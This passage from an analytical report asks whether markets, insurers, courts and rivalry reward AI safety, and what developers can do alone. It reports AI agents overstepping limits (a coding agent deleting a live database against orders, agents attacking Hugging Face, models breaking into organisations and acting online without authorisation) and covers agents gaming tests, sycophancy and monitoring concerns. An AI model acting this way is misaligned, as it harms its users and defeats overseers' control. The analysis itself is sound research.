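| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing or not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is visible | Internet worms disrupted Microsoft's customers in 2001 | Chemical emissions harmed neighbours who often did not know |
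| People can trace the cause | Inspectors could examine the remains of a boiler | Microsoft never established how hackers got its key |
| Buyers can compare products | Star ratings let shoppers compare cars | Buyers in 1956 could not tell a good seat belt from a bad one |
| Insurers have data on losses | Hartford saw many boilers fail and learned why | Reactor accidents were too rare, so insurers relied on INPO's grades |
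| Companies share a reputation | Reactor operators feared one another's mistakes | Chemical companies shared one too, but their code had no teeth |

Law usually played a part in the adoption of safety engineering. It extended boiler safety to owners without insurance, required seat belts in every car and backed INPO's inspectors. Microsoft's change in 2002, which did not last, is the clearest case of a company changing its practices mainly for its customers.

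Industries that still exist are also a biased sample. Boilers, cars and reactors were useful enough to survive their disasters, and people had time to learn from them. Leaded petrol had a much worse history. American companies sold it for cars from 1923, and the government did not finish banning it until 1996. The lead harmed children's brains slowly, no parent could trace the damage to a particular oil company, and drivers liked how their engines ran. None of the five conditions held for most of that time. Boiler engineers also had thousands of explosions to study, and even the worst did only local damage. An industry whose first serious accident is as bad as a pandemic would have to get its safety engineering right without earlier accidents to learn from.

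## Whether the market rewards safer AI

People who call safety a competitive necessity expect customers to push AI developers as they pushed Microsoft in 2002. Coding agents are a good example. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised in public, and the company started keeping customers' live data apart from the copy its agent works on, though no law required it to. An agent that exceeds its instructions wastes the customer's money, so its seller has a reason to restrain it.

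Anthropic's "race to the top" extends this argument to rivals, which have to copy whatever practices win over customers and recruits. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits this account, but the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy is also easier than obeying it in a close race, and OpenAI has kept the option of relaxing its own.

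### What business buyers ask for

Most evidence about buyers comes from companies with something to sell. Gartner advises corporate technology buyers and doesn't sell models, but its online poll, *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, is undated and had only 70 respondents. Asked for their main concern apart from cost, 36% chose performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other systems, and 23% data privacy and security. Because performance and accuracy were a single option, the poll can't show whether buyers would accept a weaker model that makes fewer mistakes.

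Futurum Group asked how companies choose AI vendors, a broader category than AI models. Expertise came up in 52% of answers and price in 45%. EY (2026) reports that business customers of telecoms companies increasingly care about a supplier's security credentials, but this finding is only loosely related to choosing a chatbot.

Companies' purchases are better evidence than their statements. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a report by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 78% of the technology chiefs surveyed had OpenAI's models in regular use and 44% had Anthropic's. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so the exact shares deserve some suspicion. Still, they add up to 122%, so at least 22% of these companies used both. A company with two suppliers can easily move work away from an unreliable model, but it can just as easily take a request that one model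 refuses and send it to the other.

Sellers also have their own idea of what safety means to a business. In *Command A* (2025), a paper on a model that Cohere sells to companies, the main concerns are whether customers can adjust what the model refuses and whether it treats people from different groups alike. Cohere keeps some core safety behaviour the same for every customer, but the features it advertises to businesses are the adjustable ones.

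A buyer who wanted the safest model would have trouble identifying it. *Lumen-bench* (2026) measured how often models that can operate software tools take harmful actions, in several languages. The most expensive group of models had the lowest typical rate, but price did not reliably predict an individual model's rate. One model that cost $0.24 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) acted harmfully 0.56% of the time, while another that cost $3.25 did so 1.22% of the time.

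A developer may lose little business even after a notorious failure. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Wired reported that the agency that buys software for the US government then dropped xAI from a planned round of deals. But the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI within a week of the posts, and the purchasing agency signed a deal with xAI that September.

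### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, partly because he thought current models too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

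On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department.

The refusal threatened much more than one contract, because military contractors also had to consider whether they could keep using Claude. Anthropic told a court in March that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts, and that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The company had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking the court for help. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the designation while it considered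 the case.

Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of people deleting ChatGPT roughly quadrupled for a day. OpenAI then amended its agreement to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly. Amodei could reasonably count that as a race to the top, since public anger made a rival tighten its terms within days.

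The original contract was worth less than 1% of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The dispute evidently didn't ruin the company, but most of its growth came from business customers and programmers, and nobody knows how many of them cared about the dispute. Many of the people who downloaded Claude may have been objecting to the government rather than comparing the safety of two products. The case is good evidence that a clear public refusal can attract customers, but weaker evidence that less dramatic work can, such as a month of extra testing, because few customers would ever hear about it. The department got a model from another developer the same day.

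### Who gains from a safer chatbot

Suppose several travel agencies put chatbots on their websites, all built on one developer's model. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations costs its agency money. Tsoy models such a market in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
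4. The agencies compete for customers.

Safety training makes mistakes rarer, which lowers the agency's cost per booking. The agency can then sell more trips, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. If there are *m* agencies, and *γ* measures how similar their trips are on a scale from 0 to 1, a small cut in costs is worth more to the agency than to the industry by a factor of

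(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

With five agencies and a *γ* of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. Extra safety training data brings diminishing returns, so each agency aims for less than 3.7 times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. If quadrupling the data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 2.4 times that amount. With two agencies, each aims for 1.4 times that amount.

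This supports the idea that competition can promote safety, but less strongly than it seems to. Industry profit is a weak standard for comparison because it ignores what customers gain from cheaper trips. Tsoy also compares the result with a broader measure that includes those gains, but that measure still leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. More competition can also reduce safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety training by about a quarter, because each agency sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per booking.

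A developer may skip safety training that is worth more than it costs, because its customers keep part of the savings. For example, $1 million of training might save $300,000 for each of five agencies that use the developer's model, or $1.5 million in total. If the developer can negotiate only half of those savings for itself, it gets back $750,000, so it would lose money and doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that its rivals also get. The problem is worse when the developer charges per use instead of a flat subscription, because per-use fees discourage the agencies from using the model as much.

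If the agencies still add their own safety training, they make up for what the developer leaves out, and the chatbots end up just as safe. But five companies waste effort repeating work that one could have done. The chatbots are less safe when the agencies add nothing and rely on the developer.

Travel agencies can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but they can't prevent the theft of the underlying AI system and have little reason to test whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes like these. It also includes only one developer, so it can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either company more careful, which is the idea behind a "race to the top."

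Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises safety or leaves it unchanged, whether it applies to the developer or the agencies. But if the minimum is too strict, the agencies may give up on chatbots or the developer may leave the market.

### When agents waste computing power

An agent that works on something other than its assigned task also costs its owner money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether that cost would restrain such agents. In the model, each company gives computing power to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its tests without writing software that does what the owner wanted. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

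As agents divert more computing power, the amount of useful AI work drops. Companies then need fewer people to work alongside the AI, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to return to its job. Pinter calls this price discipline.

Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company. Pinter gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents harming outsiders. A disaster would destroy profits but leave an agent's test score intact, so as the risk grows, the agent expects to gain less from useful work and diverts even more. Each company treats the shared risk as fixed because its own agents barely change it. In the simplest version of the model, companies therefore buy more AI capacity than is good for people.

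The two effects can produce very different outcomes in the same economy. For one set of invented values, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their computing power, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Pinter calls 3% the good outcome, but even when prices keep diversion that low, the formula for the shared danger gives about a 14% chance of a disaster, which in this example destroys 99% of output.

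To get more realistic values, Pinter asked AI models from four developers for their estimates, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1–7% of computing power, with a 0.1–1.3% chance of disaster, and that the shared danger would barely increase diversion. These answers are weak evidence of how often AI agents misbehave, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

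The main question is whether AI agents care about profit at all, since prices would not influence an agent that doesn't. In Pinter's model, companies can't switch to a developer with better-behaved agents, a possibility Pinter leaves for later research. They can pay to check their agents' work, but if they all check more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Pinter finds that companies can do better by agreeing to shift some spending from AI capacity to checking the agents' work.

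### What insurers will cover

Insurers can encourage care, as Hartford did with boilers, but insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes when the first effect is likely to outweigh the second. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents, but the company did not fund the research.

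Insurers can help only if companies would otherwise take too little care, and Trout thinks this is much less likely for small, frequent accidents that hurt customers. For example, banks hesitate to use language models for important work because the models still make up facts. A developer that solved this problem would win a lot of business, so it has a reason to try without pressure from an insurer. Research into rare catastrophes costs money up front, helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it, and wins few sales. Trout therefore expects insurers to be most useful for reducing the risk of rare catastrophes.

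Inability to pay for accidents is probably a smaller part of the problem than the race for market share and the founders' confidence in themselves. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover for one company, and concludes that the technology giants could pay it but many start-ups could not. The largest start-ups have since become far more valuable. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

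So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid large AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote an exclusion for harm from generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Either amount would cover only a tiny fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

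New insurance policies cover narrower failures. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI tool performs much worse than when the insurer assessed it. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents after they passed AIUC's tests. These policies work much like boiler insurance, with an assessment before cover begins. Sellers of agents already had a reason to fix ordinary faults, and the insurance gives them another.

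Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Trout notes that existing policies limit the payout on a single claim and almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout expects insurers to refuse new cover against AI catastrophes or to charge more than 10% of the maximum payout for it. At that rate, $1 billion of cover would cost over $100 million, compared with $0.5–5 million for a typical cyber policy of the same size. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning the risk from claims, which doesn't work for a disaster that may happen only once.

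Trout wants governments to make a few major developers buy catastrophe insurance from a specialist insurer, preferably one they own together. A wider requirement to buy small policies would do less, because insurers would compete on price and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. One objection is that insurers can't price a danger that nobody understands. Trout concedes that insurers failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during covid-19. But they did better once they started to think about a danger, even with very uncertain models, and governments didn't foresee those events any better.

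### What courts ask of a developer

American liability law doesn't list tests that developers must complete before launch. Victims usually argue afterwards that a company failed to take reasonable care, failed to warn people of a danger, or could feasibly have used a safer design. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge let her argue that the app was a product with a defective design. Companies had hoped that courts would treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, which would have made such claims much harder to bring.

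In the Raine family's suit, the parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before Google's new model. If courts accept this kind of argument, a rushed schedule becomes evidence against the developer. A careful company would then test for foreseeable harms, such as harm to a teenager who talks about suicide over hundreds of messages, and keep a record of what it fixed.

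Trout points out that the test of reasonable care has a weakness, because in practice courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer tests for a week, a week may look reasonable, so a race that shortens testing can also lower the legal standard.

Some newer rules are more specific. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and has let injured users sue companies that don't. Another California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. In the European Union, a new directive makes developers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, even if they took reasonable care. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not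 purely financial losses.

When an AI system makes a mistake, the company that deals with the customer often pays for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Tsoy also assumes that the businesses using a model bear the cost of its mistakes. These costs give airlines a good reason to demand reliable models, but they affect developers only through what airlines will pay for those models.

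### Harm that customers notice

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and how large they are. These are some of Trout's examples:

| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user acts on a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

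Developers have the strongest commercial reason to prevent the bad advice and the weakest to prevent the cybercrimes. This fits a survey that Trout cites, in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question also mentioned biased decisions, which are common and mostly small. Trout takes the difference as a sign that companies neglect catastrophes in particular, though the survey only measures opinion.

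Even when a failure is frequent and visible, the market rewards fixing it only if customers dislike it. GPT-4o became notorious for flattery in spring 2025, yet when OpenAI replaced it that August, many users demanded it back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Some of those users just liked how it wrote, but a company that looks only at what customers want could easily decide that flattery is a feature. Customers also may not object to harm that falls on other people, even when it happens every day, as with fake sexual images.

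The best reply is that precautions against ordinary failures often work against severe ones too. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it by mistake or sabotage it. A bank that trusts a developer with its records will insist on strict access controls and logs of who did what, and the developer can use the same controls to protect its model's weights. Trout similarly argues that work to prevent insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the very worst ones, as long as they have similar causes.

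This argument is strong when applied to theft and to agents that exceed their instructions, though it depends on where developers apply the precautions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a bank that checks how a developer stores the bank's records has little reason to inspect the developer's test systems. The argument is weakest for deliberate misuse. Better access controls don't stop a paying customer from asking for help with a weapon, and that customer would rather not buy a product with safeguards that block such requests.

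## How belief in a race changes decisions

Developers and governments rarely know how careful their rivals are being, so they act on what they believe. In the LessWrong stag hunt with a 20% risk of disaster, holding back is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If a few alarming speeches lower its estimate from 60% to 30%, racing becomes the better choice, even though the rival's behavior hasn't changed. The rival may then notice and start racing too.

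### The case against calling it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. Talk alone could make countries feel less secure, discourage them from working together on safety, and start a race. A real race would add pressure to cut corners, and winning it could give one group too much power.

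Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the field's future, asked in a 2023 Time essay whether racing makes sense even when others race. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank. They could all get there by stepping gently, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under everyone. Someone who mistakes this for an ordinary race will sprint. The comparison holds only if AI development carries a substantial risk of disaster, so people who think that risk is small will not accept it.

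By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was also arguing, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not obviously behave as if it were in such a race. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in an all-out race.

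Secret work is hard to judge from outside, but open publication is some evidence against it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. Chinese AI developers still publish papers and release model weights, though they could be holding back their best work.

Arbel and Tokson argue that no event like the Moon landing would end an AI race, so a government that sets out to win can't say when it may slow down. They also think that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. They worry most about safety, because a race rewards speed over caution and gives developers that neglect safety a "convenient alibi".

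Thinking of a rivalry as a race may make agreements harder to reach, but it does not rule them out. The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race when they banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972. Critics of race language therefore go too far when they say that nobody considers shared safety standards, a slower pace or agreements on military AI if the only question is who finishes first.

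### How governments talk about it

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan says that America must win just as it won the space race, and it calls for less regulation. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI in many of their systems. Few officials have said as plainly as he did that a race justifies accepting more danger. Arbel and Tokson quote his explanation that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

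Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Democrats use similar language. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

Companies have encouraged belief in a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI telling the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". The policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would.

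Abiri's first claim is well supported, since leads in AI have mostly lasted months. His second, that well-designed rules usually help innovation, is less convincing. Part of his evidence is a study of financial start-ups that raised about 15% more money after joining a regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. That makes the study poor evidence that stricter rules would help AI developers.

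China describes its aims differently. Its government did set a competitive goal in 2017, to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But in July 2025, days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The "AI Plus" plan that followed in August is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Open Magazine reports that China still promotes cooperation and rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest that others must stop it from winning.

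These statements don't settle what China intends. A country that is behind has a reason to prefer cooperation, and some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's plans. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as the ultimate aim in September 2025. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China has kept its AI rules lenient to avoid holding its companies back.

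### The case for taking the race seriously

People who defend race language can fairly say that the rivals are real. Chinese developers have powerful models and want better ones, and they will not stop because Americans no longer call it a race. An executive who is losing customers to a competitor is also under real pressure.

The strongest argument for treating AI development as a race is that one capability might be decisive. Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to build up a lead and use part of it for safety work, also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Other analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If they are right, a lead of a few months could have lasting effects even if every rival later got the same technology.

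Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lot to go well. China would have to let America reach superintelligence first, without attacking, and then accept American terms. The American government would have to care about safety and resist using the technology to entrench itself at home. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence.

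None of this rules out a decisive capability, so defenders can say that even a small chance of one justifies hurrying. But critics can make the same argument about losing control of AI, which would also be catastrophic. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. An official who overestimates the danger from the rival would accept more of that risk than the facts justify.

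### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant's, under these rules:

- In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.
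- Two safe players earned 1 point each that round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 points each.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, and someone who did so half the time faced half of it. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

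The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see their rival's last move, progress and risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected that a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on, and what each player in a pair would earn on average if both always made the same choice.

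| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would have lost most of their money. But a player who chose Unsafe only once in nine rounds faced a 10% risk, and that one move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. This may be why the higher maximum didn't discourage unsafe play.

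People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the other groups had played. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the difference may reflect who took part as well as the risk they faced.

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time played it about 65–70% of the time if the rival had just done so. But the effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance when the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

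The claim in the title, that people take more risks when they are falling behind, is plausible, but the experiment's evidence for it is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from, for example, 50% to 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the leaders were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

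The game can show how people respond to a rival when unsafe work is faster. Its rules made unsafe work faster, so it isn't evidence that the same is true in AI. It also leaves out harm to anyone except the winner. Most importantly for the argument about language, every participant was in a race, so there is no comparison group of people who weren't.

### The same game under another name

A better test of race language is to give two groups the same game under different names. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) did this with the prisoner's dilemma, telling some players that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

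Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) also got less cooperation when they named the game after the stock market, but the difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other. This suggests that the name changed what players expected each other to do, rather than what they wanted themselves. If race language works the same way, it should matter most when countries or companies can't see what their rivals are doing.

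In *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, language models played the game that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, about as often as people did, but its rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, was almost no help in predicting the model's.

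Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average. It nearly always did so when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This roughly matches the payoffs, since two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only at the lowest risk.

The researchers also presented the same rules to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as eight different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". The model never chose Unsafe in the story about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in others. This is weak evidence of a framing effect, because the story made a difference only when P meant Safe, and the model had failed a test of whether it understood the game.

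The researchers ran their main comprehension test only on Qwen, so it is unclear how well the other models understood the rules. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised unsafe play by those other models by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. Language models are therefore a poor guide to what executives or officials would do in a race.

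### Two rivals who were further behind than they seemed

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team read German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

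The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the project, but the work continued after that fear was gone. Defenders of racing can fairly argue that America was right to start, since nobody knew in 1939 how far Germany would get. The example is still relevant because, as Rendall and colleagues note, an American government commission in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

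The "missile gap" is a clearer case of a mistaken belief. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had more.

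Kennedy sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office, and the build-up continued after the gap vanished. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

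## What a company can do on its own

A developer that can't be sure what its rivals will do still has several choices between full speed and a complete stop. It can limit who gets a finished model, require evidence of safety before training starts, delay using a new model in its own research, or halt some of its training. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic tried all of these in 2026.

| Course | What slows | What continues | Main risk it leaves |
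|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Sales to most customers | Training, and use by staff | Theft and accidents inside the company |
| Safety case before training | The start of a new model | Sale and use of existing models | A mistake in the safety case |
| Wait before research use | Building the next model with the newest one | Research with older models | Theft, and accidents in other uses |
| Pause in training | Models already in development | Sales of released models | Misuse of released models |
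| Delay to pre-training | The next generation | Sales and small-scale research | Accidents with existing models |

### Limiting who gets the model

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI very little because GPT-2 wasn't for sale. But staging a release works only until somebody else offers something similar, and in August two graduates of Brown University published a copy they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

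Frontier developers now mostly keep their weights private, so they can withdraw access after granting it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that run or defend important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Most other customers had to wait until June. The head start was useful only if those organisations could install repairs faster than rivals could build a similar model.

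OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September instead of holding back the whole model. Axios reported, however, that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Few customers need those abilities, so the restriction loses far fewer sales than withholding the model would. But it depends on filters that someone may bypass, and security engineers outside the group have to use a weaker tool.

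Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 launches between mid-October and 18 November. The source is weak, but if its count is right, Google's caution with Argon did not delay its other models for long.

Limits on customers do not prevent accidents inside the company or in outside tests. Staff often run a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out what it can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Claude models that broke into three organisations were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI's agents attacked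 Hugging Face during an internal test.

A company can also release a model to its own staff in stages. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's account of how Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment" of one frontier model. The company limited what staff could do with the model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Anthropic uses Claude to write more than 80% of its new code, so restricting internal use may be a bigger sacrifice than launching late.

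### Evidence before training

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one from the operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, whereas a company running an ordinary test can go ahead unless somebody finds a problem.

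Writing a safety case before training an AI model is awkward because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can show that its servers would resist thieves and that its monitoring catches misbehaviour by its current best model, but not how the new model will behave, since training can change behaviour a great deal. A sensible developer would therefore update the case at set points during training, and stop training if the evidence no longer supported it. The case causes no delay if the developer finishes it before its chips are available.

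In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic decided that training its next generation of models would require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before using a major new training method, the company also assesses whether the method is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model. For example, a method might make a model cleverer but leave its written reasoning unreadable. The weakness is that Anthropic makes these judgements itself. Rodriguez points out that each developer sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

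### A fortnight's wait before research

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones, but exempts safety and security work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the rule as experimental.

The better the new model is, the more research a company loses by waiting to use it. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a company that waits 14 days loses 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If it makes research three times as fast, the company loses 28 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while progress is gradual, but a lot after a sudden jump, when people most need time to study the new model. In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

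The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule, because a manager in a hurry could describe a lot of research as safety work. InstructGPT's training, for example, made the model both better behaved and more useful. Outsiders also can't see whether staff follow the rule.

Anthropic has tried to address the second problem by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it, because both have intellectual property to protect. Any gap in access matters for the race as well as for public trust, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies between the two boundaries keep to a slower pace only if each can soon see what the other is building.

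### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

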